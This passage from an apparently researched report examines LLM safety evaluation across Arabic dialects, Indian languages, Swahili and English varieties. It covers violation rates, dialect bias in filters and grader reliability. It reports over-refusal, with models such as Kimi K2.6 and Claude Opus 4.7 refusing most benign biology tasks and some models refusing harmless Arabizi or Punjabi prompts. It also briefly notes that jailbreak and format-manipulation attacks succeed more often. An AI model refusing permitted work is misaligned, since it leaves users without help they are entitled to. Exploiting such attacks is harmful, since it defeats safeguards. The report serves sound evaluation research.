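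Three Arabic-centered models, eleven categories and five dialects make 165 comparisons with MSA. Even if dialect never made a difference, up to about eight of them would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The researchers corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth one with 0.05 × k ÷ 165. The largest p-value at or below its threshold counts as significant, along with every smaller one. On average, at most about 5% of the changes counted as significant should be false alarms.

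In this dataset, the largest p-value that passed was 0.0064. Seven changes in the same direction give a p-value of 0.016, so a cell needed at least eight changed outcomes to pass.

These rules make problems harder to detect in safer models, because a model that rarely fails has few outcomes that can change. Seventeen of ALLaM's 55 cells had fewer than six changed outcomes, compared with seven of Fanar's and none of Karnak's. An uninterpreted cell may still contain a real problem. Fanar's violation rate for child sexual exploitation doubled from 4.7% in MSA to 9.4% in Moroccan Arabic, with five prompts becoming unsafe and none becoming safe. If twice as many prompts showed the same pattern, ten would become unsafe and none safe, giving a p-value of 0.002, which is small enough to pass. More prompts would therefore be especially useful in the most serious categories.

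### Three Arabic-centered models

Of the 165 changes, 26 pass the corrected test, of which 19 are increases and 7 are decreases. The models differ greatly. The violation rates in the table are category-balanced averages.

| Model | Rate in MSA | Rate in the dialects | Mean Dialect Shift, in points (95% interval) | Category changes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 5.8% to 8.3% | −0.8 (−1.7 to +0.1) | 2 increases, 7 decreases |
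| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.5% to 13.6% | +1.5 (+0.4 to +2.6) | 2 increases |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 24.1% to 26.6% | +3.9 (+2.7 to +5.1) | 15 increases |

Karnak does worse in dialect across many types of harm. Its violation rate was clearly higher than in MSA for privacy in all five dialects, for nonviolent crimes in four and for violent crimes in three. The rate for indiscriminate weapons rose from 42.9% in MSA to 59.3% in Lebanese Arabic. Karnak's highest rate was for intellectual property, at close to 60% in all six varieties. Testing only in MSA would have revealed the intellectual property problem but understated the weapons problem.

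Fanar's average increase is small but probably real. Only two of its category changes, intellectual property in Saudi Arabic and nonviolent crimes in Moroccan Arabic, pass the test. The average combines evidence from all the named categories, so it can reveal a slight drop in safety in dialect even when most individual cells are too small to show where it occurs.

ALLaM's average shows no clear overall shift, but it combines large changes in opposite directions. The rate for intellectual property rose in every dialect, from 22.9% in MSA to between 28.3% and 40.4%, although only the Saudi and Moroccan increases are individually significant. The rate for indiscriminate weapons fell in every dialect, from 19.5% in MSA to between 7.4% and 14.3%. These two categories contain less than 5% of the prompts but make up two elevenths of the category-balanced average.

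Removing either category would change the conclusion about ALLaM.

| Categories included | ALLaM's mean Dialect Shift |
|---|---|
| All eleven | −0.8 points |
| Without indiscriminate weapons | About 0 |
| Without intellectual property | About −1.8 points |

In Moroccan Arabic, leaving out intellectual property reverses the sign of ALLaM's DS. The changes in all eleven categories add up to about 9.7 points, which gives a DS of 9.7 ÷ 11, or +0.9. Intellectual property adds 17.5 points to that total, and the other ten changes add up to −7.8, so the DS without it is −0.8. This is the only one of the 15 combinations of model and dialect in which removing a single category reverses the sign. The original shift was too small to distinguish from zero, so the overall results don't show that ALLaM is more or less safe in Moroccan Arabic than in MSA.

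Small categories have this much influence because each response in them counts for more. One extra unsafe response about child sexual exploitation raises the category-balanced average by 0.09 percentage points, while one about hate raises it by less than 0.01. Category balancing makes failures in small categories easier to see, but it also makes the average more sensitive to chance in them.

No dialect was the worst for every model. The highest average was in Moroccan Arabic for ALLaM and in Lebanese Arabic for Fanar and Karnak. The graders' ability to read dialect probably had little effect on these results, because the models mostly answered in MSA whichever variety the prompt used. Human reviewers examined 1,440 of the three models' responses and identified 98.5% as MSA.

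Everyday wording can also get safer responses than formal wording, as ALLaM's results on weapons suggest. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on harmful requests in formal and colloquial Bengali. Models gave partly or fully harmful responses to 63.3% of the formal prompts and 45.8% of the colloquial ones. But the formal prompts resembled newspaper investigations, while the colloquial ones asked for help as if from a friend or in an emergency, so the apparent purpose of the requests could explain the difference as well as the wording.

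### The low rates in ArabicDialectSafety

Another Arabic test found much lower violation rates. For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 24,051 harmful and harmless prompts in MSA and in Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan Arabic. They gave 500 of the harmful prompts to seven models. The share of responses that GPT-5.2 classified as unsafe ranged from 0.2% to 4.6% across the models.

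| Model | Unsafe responses (of 500) | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 23 | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 2.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8 | 1.6% |
| Fanar 2 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 | 0.2% |

Fanar 2 had a violation rate of 1.0% in ArabicDialectSafety and 9.2% in SalamahBench. ArabicDialectSafety has no category for intellectual property or weapons, but this explains little of the difference. In Modern Standard Arabic, Fanar 2's rate was still about 8% on the five SalamahBench categories most similar to those in ArabicDialectSafety, such as hate and violent crimes.

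The counting rules explain more of the difference. Without the "controversial" responses, Fanar's rate in SalamahBench is 4.2%. The prompts also differ, because Abdelnasser and colleagues included some that their original authors designed to get around safeguards, which would be expected to produce more failures.

The most important difference may be the grader, GPT-5.2. When Zaghouani and colleagues had one person relabel 242 of the responses, GPT-5.2 agreed with this person on 77.7% and tended to miss unsafe responses. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.44. The researchers therefore describe the published rates as conservative.

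The agreement figures suggest that the rates could be far too low. GPT-5.2 flagged only 60 of the 3,500 responses in the test, so the reported agreement and kappa are possible only if the person judged about 70 or more of the 242 responses unsafe and GPT-5.2 missed at least 30 of those. If the relabeled responses that GPT-5.2 had passed were a random sample, this person would judge about a fifth of all the responses it passed unsafe. The true share could be much lower if the researchers chose difficult cases for the check.

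The published rates are also averages over all six varieties, and MSA accounts for 48% of the full dataset. If the 500 prompts had the same mix, about 50 were in Moroccan Arabic and 20 in Algerian. If all five of Fanar's unsafe responses were to the Algerian prompts, its violation rate would be 25% in Algerian Arabic and 0% in every other variety. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. ArabicDialectSafety is good evidence that the tested models refuse or safely answer many harmful requests from native speakers, but it can't show that they are equally safe in every dialect.

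### A harm classifier's errors in Moroccan Arabic

Zaghouani and colleagues also tested classifiers that label the prompts themselves as safe or unsafe. Products can use these classifiers to block a request before the language model answers it. The best was MARBERTv2, a smaller Arabic model that they trained further on their data. It correctly labeled 97% of 4,810 test prompts, but only 87% of those in Moroccan Arabic. Accuracy in the other five varieties ranged from 96% to 99%.

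Moroccan prompts made up about a tenth of this test but accounted for roughly 60 of the classifier's 143 errors. A shortage of Moroccan training examples probably doesn't explain this, because the dataset contained slightly more Moroccan prompts than Egyptian ones. Zaghouani and colleagues suggest that the Arabic text used to build models like MARBERTv2 includes too little from Morocco and its neighbors.

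When the classifier also had to name the type of harm, its average F1 score was 0.69 in Moroccan Arabic, 0.80 in Algerian and between 0.84 and 0.92 in the other varieties. The Moroccan score may be lower partly because of how the average was calculated. The classifier's accuracy was 81% in both Moroccan and Algerian Arabic, but the dataset has no Moroccan adult content prompts. If the software counted that empty category as a score of zero, an average of 0.80 over six categories would become 0.69 over seven.

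The mix of topics also makes the dialects hard to compare. The classifier recognized adult content most accurately (98.6%), and adult content makes up more than half of the Egyptian prompts. The classifier could therefore do better in Egyptian Arabic partly because the Egyptian prompts are easier. SalamahBench avoids this problem because each category has the same requests in every variety.

### Machine-made dialect text

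That advantage depends on translations that preserve the request and sound like something a person would write. A native speaker reviewed 120 Egyptian prompts in SalamahBench and, on a five-point scale, rated the translations 4.98 for preserving the harmful intent and 4.59 for sounding like real Egyptian Arabic. Abdelnasser and colleagues had not yet completed similar reviews for the other four dialects, including Moroccan, where Qwen's overall rate was highest. They had another Gemini model score a sample of translations in all five dialects, but that model could share some of the translator's weaknesses.

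SalamahBench also lacks a reworded MSA version of each prompt. Rewording a request changes some responses even when the variety of Arabic stays the same, and machine rewriting might make requests systematically blunter or more polite. If Gemini also reworded each prompt in MSA, testers could see how much of the change in responses came from the dialect.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a similar control in *Not Safe for All*, a study of English dialects. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 prompts for image generators in five varieties, including African American, Indian and Jamaican English, and then ran safety filters on the prompts. To check whether the filters were reacting to any unfamiliar text, they also added enough typing errors to the standard English versions to change them about as much as the dialect did, as measured by a similarity model.

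LatentGuard caught more harmful prompts in African American English than in standard English (52% against 37%), while OpenAI's moderation tool caught fewer (26.9% against 30.0%). Typing errors slightly reduced LatentGuard's detection rate. OpenAI's tool caught 25.4% of harmful prompts in Jamaican English, 4.6 points below its rate in standard English. Typing errors alone reduced its rate by 2.8 points in that comparison, so much of the drop may reflect unfamiliar spelling rather than dialect. The tool also caught slightly fewer harmful prompts in Egyptian Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic (25.2% against 27.7%).

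These results concern filters that screen prompts, so they don't show how often a chatbot gives an unsafe response. Kim and colleagues also used machine-generated dialect text that native speakers had not reviewed.

Little work on English dialects resembles SalamahBench. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two open-weight models almost never refused when a short instruction was in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. But the prompts were beginnings of Wikipedia sentences on sensitive topics such as race and religion, and answering them was usually harmless. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) tested the safety of models in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil and found serious gaps in the models' safeguards.

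The closest comparison involves Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole that linguists usually treat as a separate language. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* paired 400 English prompts, 100 in each of four harm categories, with Pidgin versions, and native speakers graded the responses. The highest violation rate in Pidgin was 44%, for prompts about cultural stereotypes and discrimination. More than half of the original prompts described situations specific to Nigeria, such as false political stories on WhatsApp. Tests that only use prompts translated from standard English would probably miss many of the harmful requests that dialect speakers make.

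## Refusals of harmless requests, by language, dialect and user

Most of the language and dialect tests above used only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have had a violation rate of zero. A low violation rate for one group of users can therefore mean that the model handles their harmful requests well, or that it refuses too many of their requests, harmful or not.

A refusal rate over a mix of prompts combines two errors: answering requests the model should refuse, and refusing requests it should answer. In this invented example, each model gets 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

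| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 5 | 50% |
| Model B | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Model C | 100 | 80 | 90% |

Models A and B have the same overall rate, although model B does no better than chance. Model C has the best result on harmful requests but refuses four out of five harmless ones.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) traces tests of over-refusal back to XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Among the 32 models evaluated with OR-Bench, a later test with 80,000 prompts, the safer ones tended to refuse more harmless requests. RefusalBench, which covers biology, keeps the task the same and changes only how dangerous the subject is, which neither earlier test did.

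### The same biology task at three levels of risk

RefusalBench has 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in a set describe the same protein-design task but name different proteins. In one set, the user wants to design a protein that binds tightly to a target, which is a human protein in the benign version, a tuberculosis protein in the borderline version and a bacterial toxin in the "dual-use" version, where the work could serve either legitimate research or an attack. Weidener and colleagues gave each prompt to 19 models five times in May 2026, and three other models classified the responses.

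They also wrote 15 clearly dangerous prompts, which ask for help making something more harmful and state no medical or defensive purpose. Eight models refused at least 95% of these. The same eight refused between 3.0% and 91.5% of the benign prompts.

| Model | Overall refusal rate | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Difference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
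| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 32.3% | 100% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |

The last column is a standard statistic called Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

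J is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign one, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often. Kimi K2.6 has the highest overall refusal rate of the 19 models, but its J is close to zero because it refuses almost everything. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by overall refusal rate and first by J.

The overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.9% for Opus 4.7, entirely because of benign and borderline prompts. Opus 4.7 refused everything Opus 4.6 had refused, plus 21 benign prompts and two borderline ones. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so it would be misleading to read the higher rate as greater caution about dangerous biology. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table, so the figures are better evidence about the overall rate as a measure than about what a researcher would encounter today.

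The difference score assumes that a good model refuses the dual-use prompts, which is debatable. These prompts still have a legitimate research purpose. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin could be useful in a treatment. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores only 0.13 because it rarely refuses the dual-use prompts, but it refused 96% of the clearly dangerous ones. If the clearly dangerous prompts replace the dual-use prompts in the formula, its score rises to 0.92, second to Grok's 0.97. Weidener and colleagues report both versions of the score. Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 score below 0.25 in both, so the finding that they refuse too much is more reliable than any judgment about Gemini.

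The benign refusal rate is an average over eight kinds of task. The four Claude models together refused 43.8% of the benign prompts, but only 10.1% of those about predicting a protein's structure and 83.6% of those about designing enzymes. They refused all the benign prompts about making a protein more stable, though there were only three. GPT-5.5 had a lower overall refusal rate than any of the Claude models, but it refused 97% of the prompts asking for data-analysis code, across all three risk levels. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused about half as many of those. A biologist who mainly needs code could therefore be worse off with GPT-5.5, even though it refuses less overall.

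Some of these refusals may come from a filter in Anthropic's service rather than from the model. Of the Claude refusals, 99.8% got the same label, a reference to safety policy, and Weidener and colleagues think a few standard refusal messages explain this better than case-by-case reasoning. A filter could produce such messages before or after the model runs. A user can't tell the difference, but a developer trying to reduce over-refusal would need to know whether to change the filter or the model.

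Over-refusal in biology also depends heavily on the prompts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for Beam and 12 other models on a benchmark from the biosecurity organization SecureBio. The models responded as expected to between 97.2% and 100% of 144 harmless scientific questions, some of them on sensitive topics. RefusalBench asks for detailed design work, which probably looks more dangerous than a question. The models that rarely over-refused on SecureBio's test were also weak at refusing its high-risk requests. Beam refused 64.6% of those, and only one model refused more.

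### Harmless prompts in Indian languages and Swahili

For *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), native speakers translated 500 English prompts into each of 12 South Asian languages. The prompts included 125 harmless ones, such as a question about the capital of the Indian state of Kerala. The researchers tested ten models and used GPT-4o to label each response as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

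They put the refusal rate on harmless prompts at 4% to 9% overall, but some combinations of model and language were far worse.

| Model and language | Harmless prompts refused (of 125) | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Punjabi | 77 | 61.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B, Hindi | 42 | 33.6% |
| Mistral 7B, Bengali | 38 | 30.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B, Malayalam | 33 | 26.4% |
| Mistral 7B, Odia | 30 | 24.0% |
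| Llama 4, Telugu | 29 | 23.2% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, both small, old models, account for nine of the ten highest rates. The Punjabi result is a poor guide to current chatbots, but it shows how far one cell can be from the average. The amount of text available in a language doesn't fully explain the pattern, since Qwen's highest rate was in Hindi, one of the best-resourced of the twelve languages.

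Over all prompts and languages, Mistral had the highest refusal rate of the ten models (35.3%) but also the second-highest rate of responses labeled unsafe (45.5%). Poor comprehension could contribute to both rates. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri told the grader to label factually incorrect responses unsafe, so a confused answer could count as unsafe. A statement that the model can't read Punjabi could also count as a refusal.

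Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) found the opposite pattern when they compared English and Swahili in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to finish 4,900 sentences in each language, made by combining 50 templates, such as "A … is known for," with the names of social groups. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones, while Gemini refused none in either language.

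GPT-5.2 refused only 3.4% of the English prompts, but 104 of the 169 refusals concerned race or ethnicity. The paper gives refusal rates of 17.8% for "Black person," 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person." These are probably shares of all refusals, because they match 30, 20 and 15 of the 169. As a rate for one group's 50 templates, 17.8% would mean an impossible 8.9 refusals. If they are shares, GPT-5.2 refused 60% of the prompts about a Black person, 40% of those about an Asian person and 30% of those about a Jewish person.

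Zhang, Njuguna and Feng call these false refusals because the templates are neutral. That label is disputable, since completing a sentence about what a whole group is known for can easily produce a stereotype. Their grader found stereotypes in 43.4% of GPT-5.2's English completions and 44.8% of its Swahili ones. Refusing some of these prompts could be reasonable, but a policy of refusing them in English and never in Swahili is hard to defend.

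The refusals may also distort the comparison of stereotypes. On race and ethnicity, 39.2% of completions contained a stereotype in English and 51.2% in Swahili, a gap of 12 percentage points. The paper's statistical test implies 600 prompts on this topic in each language, so about 235 English completions contained stereotypes. If the grader counted all 104 refusals as free of stereotypes, the rate among the prompts that GPT-5.2 answered in English was 235 ÷ 496, or about 47%. The gap would then be about 4 points, and most of the apparent increase in Swahili would come from fewer refusals in Swahili.

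The Swahili prompts came from Google Translate, and native speakers found systematic errors in them. Some group names may have lost the associations that trigger a refusal in English. Even so, the two studies together show that no simple rule predicts which languages get more refusals. Mistral refused far too many harmless requests in Punjabi, while GPT-5.2 refused fewer in Swahili than in English.

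### Arabic dialects and Arabic in Latin letters

Separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts can show which error changes with dialect. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) measured both rates for five models on 210 harmful and 520 harmless prompts. Each prompt appears in Modern Standard Arabic, Egyptian Arabic, Levantine Arabic, a noisy-text version, and Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters.

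ALLaM 7B refused almost the same share of harmful prompts in Egyptian Arabic (95.2%) as in Modern Standard Arabic (94.8%). But it refused 31.3% of harmless prompts in Egyptian Arabic, nearly three times the 10.8% it refused in Modern Standard Arabic. A benchmark with only harmful prompts, such as SalamahBench, can't detect this difference, so ALLaM would seem to work equally well in both.

The largest changes were in Arabizi.

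| Model | Harmless refused, MSA | Harmless refused, Arabizi | Harmful refused, MSA | Harmful refused, Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 10.8% | 45.0% | 94.8% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.0% | 49.6% | 94.3% | 83.8% |
| Fanar 9B | 5.8% | 3.3% | 93.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.0% | 8.3% | 88.6% | 30.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 6.0% | 14.6% | 86.2% | 22.9% |

All five models were worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones than they were in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), but in different ways. ALLaM and Llama refused almost half of the harmless prompts. Fanar refused even fewer harmless prompts than in MSA, but it also stopped refusing most of the harmful ones. An average over the five models would describe none of them well, because it would show a moderate rise in one kind of error and a large rise in the other.

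The Arabizi figures are rough. GPT-4o mini produced the prompts, and annotators who checked 30 of them found six unnatural and two invalid or changed in meaning. The automatic grader was also less accurate in Arabizi (77.5%) than in MSA (90%). These errors are unlikely to explain a rise from 10.8% to 45.0%, but they make smaller differences between models hard to interpret.

Zbib and colleagues also tried to improve the models with further training. After ten steps of training only on refusals, ALLaM refused 100% of harmful prompts and 99.9% of harmless ones. When they mixed in helpful answers, ALLaM's refusal rate on a separate set of 12,077 prompts, mostly in MSA, rose from 86.2% to 92.3% for harmful prompts and fell from 19.4% to 16.5% for harmless ones.

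Little of this improvement carried over to Arabizi. ALLaM still refused 43.3% of the harmless Arabizi prompts, and Llama's rate rose from 49.6% to 57.1%. This may be because the harmful examples in the training data were all in MSA, but the researchers didn't test this by training a model on Arabizi. A developer who checked the new models only in MSA would see ALLaM improve on both errors but miss its refusals of harmless Arabizi prompts.

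### Separating dialect from unfamiliar spelling

A model could refuse more dialect prompts because it associates the dialect with harm, or because any unusual text makes it refuse more often. ALLaM refused 33.8% of the harmless Arabic prompts when they were written in noisy text, slightly more than in Egyptian Arabic, so unfamiliar text alone might explain the Egyptian result. But nobody matched the amount of noise to the size of the dialect change, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

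In their study of image-generator filters, Kim and colleagues added typing errors that changed the standard English prompts about as much as the dialect did. If a filter reacts only to unfamiliar text, the errors and the dialect should change its results by about the same amount. Any remaining difference is better evidence that the filter reacts to the dialect itself.

NSFW-T, an open-source filter, wrongly flagged 15.6% of 2,400 harmless prompts in standard English and 43.8% in Chicano English, a variety spoken in Mexican American communities. Equally unfamiliar misspellings, used as a control, lowered the rate by 0.1 percentage points, so almost the entire increase came from features of the dialect.

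The same control weakened the evidence of dialect bias in another filter, LatentGuard. Its rate of false flags was 2.7 points higher in Jamaican English than in standard English, but typing errors alone raised the rate by 5.2 points.

NSFW-T flagged 32.4% of harmless prompts in African American English, 15.7% in Indian English and 8.0% in Jamaican English. Its average over the five dialects in the study was about 24%, which is three times the rate for Jamaican English and slightly more than half the rate for Chicano English.

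Subtracting one rate from another can hide a change too, as NSFW-T's results in African American English show.

| NSFW-T | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 71.6% | 15.6% | 56.0 points |
| African American English | 88.1% | 32.4% | 55.7 points |

The percentage of harmful prompts the filter blocks minus the percentage of harmless prompts it blocks, known as Youden's J, is almost identical in the two varieties. Yet the filter wrongly blocks twice as many harmless prompts in African American English, because it flags more prompts of both kinds in that variety. Testers therefore need to publish both rates for each group, even when they rank models by the difference.

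Kim and colleagues then trained filters of the same type on different mixtures of text. Filters trained only on standard English averaged 95.0% accuracy, but only 68.2% in the worst combination of dialect and harmfulness. When 1% of the training text was in dialect, the worst result rose to 99.5%. This suggests that developers may not need much dialect text. But GPT-5.4 translated both the training and test prompts, and the harmless and harmful prompts came from two different datasets. The filters could have learned to recognize the datasets' styles, so their accuracy on text from real dialect speakers would probably be lower.

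### Stated identity and dialect

Models may respond differently when users say who they are than when their writing reveals it. Haq and Saldías describe an earlier study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which added short user biographies to multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B gave less accurate answers, withheld information more often and were more patronizing when the biography described someone who had limited English, had little education or lived outside the United States.

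Haq and Saldías used 2,219 unfinished Wikipedia sentences to compare the effects of a user's stated identity and dialect on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. In some versions, the user claimed to be a Black, Singaporean or white man working as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no biography but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish or standard English.

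Stating an identity raised the refusal rate, whereas dialect reduced it to nearly zero. For users who said they were Black, the answers were also less similar to the original Wikipedia text. Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training has taught the models to react to explicit words for social groups, which the dialect instructions don't contain. GPT-5.2 refused in English but not in Swahili, which fits this explanation, although neither study examined the models' internal workings.

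Dialect users got fewer refusals, but the answers they received, though somewhat closer to Wikipedia, were also more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion. This trade-off might suit users who want direct answers more than those who rely on the model to avoid hostile content.

The study collected thousands of responses but used only one wording of the instruction for each dialect. The African American English instruction began with "Yo," and the Singlish one with "Eh," so a casual tone could explain part of the effect. A casual instruction in standard English would test this, much as the typing errors did for image filters. The sentences to complete were also all in standard English, whereas someone might write an entire message in dialect. No user in the study both stated an identity and wrote in dialect, so the results don't show which would affect the responses more when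 a person does both.

Dialect and explicit identity labels sometimes bias models in the same direction. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had three models rate 2,019 tweets in African American English and standard English versions with the same meaning. The models tended to rate the African American English versions as less intelligent, less polite and less articulate. The gap grew when the models rated both versions together, and in two of the three models it grew further when the prompt also named the dialects.

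These ratings involve no refusals, so a refusal rate would not show any of the unequal treatment. The tweets are also more realistic than most dialect prompts in safety tests, because real Twitter users wrote the African American English versions and people translated them into standard English.

### Responses between a refusal and a full answer

A model can withhold help without refusing, by answering only part of a question or adding so many warnings that the response contains little else. Weidener and colleagues recorded such responses separately. The table shows how four models in RefusalBench responded to the dual-use prompts. Three of the rows add up to slightly less than 100% because a few responses were unusable.

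| Model | Refusal | Partial answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.0% | 64.3% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.0% | 3.8% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 36.2% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% | 0.4% | 98.3% |

The two Gemini models differ by 14 percentage points in refusal rate but by 77 points in the share of full answers. Counting only refusals makes DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 look the same, although DeepSeek R1 withheld some information in more than a third of its responses.

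Whether a partial answer is good depends on what the model left out. OpenAI trains its newer models to give partial help where that is safe, so a partial answer to a dual-use prompt could be the intended behavior, or it could be usable instructions with a warning attached. Among the nine models that often gave partial answers and seldom refused, only 32.4% of their partial answers cited a safety concern. The label doesn't measure how useful the rest of the response would be to an attacker.

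Across all 19 models, 20% of responses to benign prompts were refusals, and roughly another 18% were incomplete or evasive. A test that counted only refusals would therefore miss almost half of the cases in which a researcher with a harmless question didn't get a full answer.

The same problem arises with harmful prompts, where a response that isn't a refusal may still be safe. Zbib and colleagues had people examine 44 responses that didn't effectively refuse harmful Arabic prompts. Of these, 25 were harmful, nine mixed a refusal with other content, six were confused or irrelevant, and four steered the user toward something safe. Fanar's low refusal rate on harmful Arabizi prompts therefore doesn't mean that it gave harmful help whenever it didn't refuse, and some of its replies may have been nonsense.

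In some languages, unclear responses may be more common than refusals. In Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's tests, which include harmful prompts, 53.8% of Qwen 1.5's responses in Odia and 35.4% of Llama 3.3's were labeled ambiguous. The tests' length limit may explain some of these labels. The researchers cut off every response at 200 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and models often need more tokens to express the same thing in Indian scripts. In one Kannada example, the grader chose "ambiguous" because the answer was incomplete. A longer limit would show how many of the Odia responses were evasive rather than cut off.

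## Human grading and the reliability of automatic graders

Most published violation rates come from automatic graders. If a grader makes more mistakes in one language or harm category than in another, its results can show a difference even when the model behaves the same way in both. People have to read some of the responses to find out whether a difference comes from the model or the grader.

### How a grader can create a false gap

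A grader's recall is the share of unsafe responses that it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. If p is the true violation rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

measured rate = (p × r) + (1 − p) × f

Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 10% of prompts in each of two languages, A and B. The automatic grader never flags a safe response, but it flags a much larger share of the unsafe ones in language A than in language B.

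| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 10% | 10% |
| Unsafe responses caught | 90% | 50% |
| Measured violation rate | 9% | 5% |

The model seems to fail nearly twice as often in language A. Adding more prompts would make both figures more precise without closing the gap. The same errors can hide a real difference. If the true rate in language B were 18%, the measured rate would be 9% in both languages.

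Testers who know the recall and false-alarm rate in each language can correct the result:

p = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

For language B, this gives 5% ÷ 50%, or 10%. But the recall is also an estimate. If people find 50 unsafe responses in language B and the grader caught 25 of them, its recall could be from about 37% to 63%. The true violation rate would then be between about 8% and 14%.

### A joint test with human graders

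*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which people labeled the responses in every language. Government AI institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Persian, Swahili and Telugu. The results were published in January 2026, about a year after the tests, and both models are now old. The report calls the models Model A and Model B without revealing which is which.

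The full set has 699 prompts, and the institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations. There are 148 prompts on privacy and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and nonviolent crime. The other 251 are adversarial prompts, which try to trick the model into breaking an instruction, such as one to keep a password secret. Some languages had only part of the set. The Persian and Cantonese versions, for example, left out the adversarial prompts.

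Annotators marked a response as acceptable if it was safe and relevant. On average across languages, they accepted 85.1% of Model A's responses and 73.7% of Model B's. The acceptance rate in every language was within roughly 10 to 15 percentage points of the English rate, and Vij and colleagues conclude that safeguards in other languages are generally slightly weaker.

The results for adversarial prompts were much worse. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time. The Korean team found 127 cases in which an attack worked in only one of the two languages, 98 in Korean and 29 in English. The type of attack mattered too. In French, both models resisted more than 90% of attempts to disguise forbidden words but only about 20% of attacks that manipulated the format of the answer.

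The pattern reversed for privacy, where English did worse than the other languages. The acceptability rate in English was about 8 points below that of the best language for Model A and about 14 points below for Model B.

A language can score slightly worse than English overall and still differ greatly from it in both categories. The next table uses the test's prompt counts with invented results.

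| Category | Prompts | Unacceptable in English | Unacceptable in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts | 251 | 63 (25%) | 113 (45%) |
| Privacy | 148 | 30 (20%) | 13 (9%) |
| Other three categories | 300 | 24 (8%) | 21 (7%) |
| All | 699 | 117 (17%) | 147 (21%) |

The other language is only 4 points worse overall because its better privacy results offset part of a 20-point deficit on adversarial prompts. Gains and losses also offset each other in the real French results, which differed from the English ones by only about 1 point on average. Both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points worse on the adversarial prompts.

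English scored poorly on privacy partly because the models often warned the user and then helped anyway. But different people graded each language, often with only one annotator, and the English grading may have been stricter. For example, when asked in English for a named student's mock exam results, one model requested more details about the student, and the annotator marked this unacceptable because the model should have refused. Comparing English with the best of nine other languages also exaggerates the gap, because the top language's lead is probably partly due to luck. Across all the categories, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches with English to real differences in the responses, so differences between annotators probably explain only a minority of them.

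### Where graders and people disagree

The institutes also had a third model grade the responses. Its labels differed from the annotators' in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, the figure was 5% or less.

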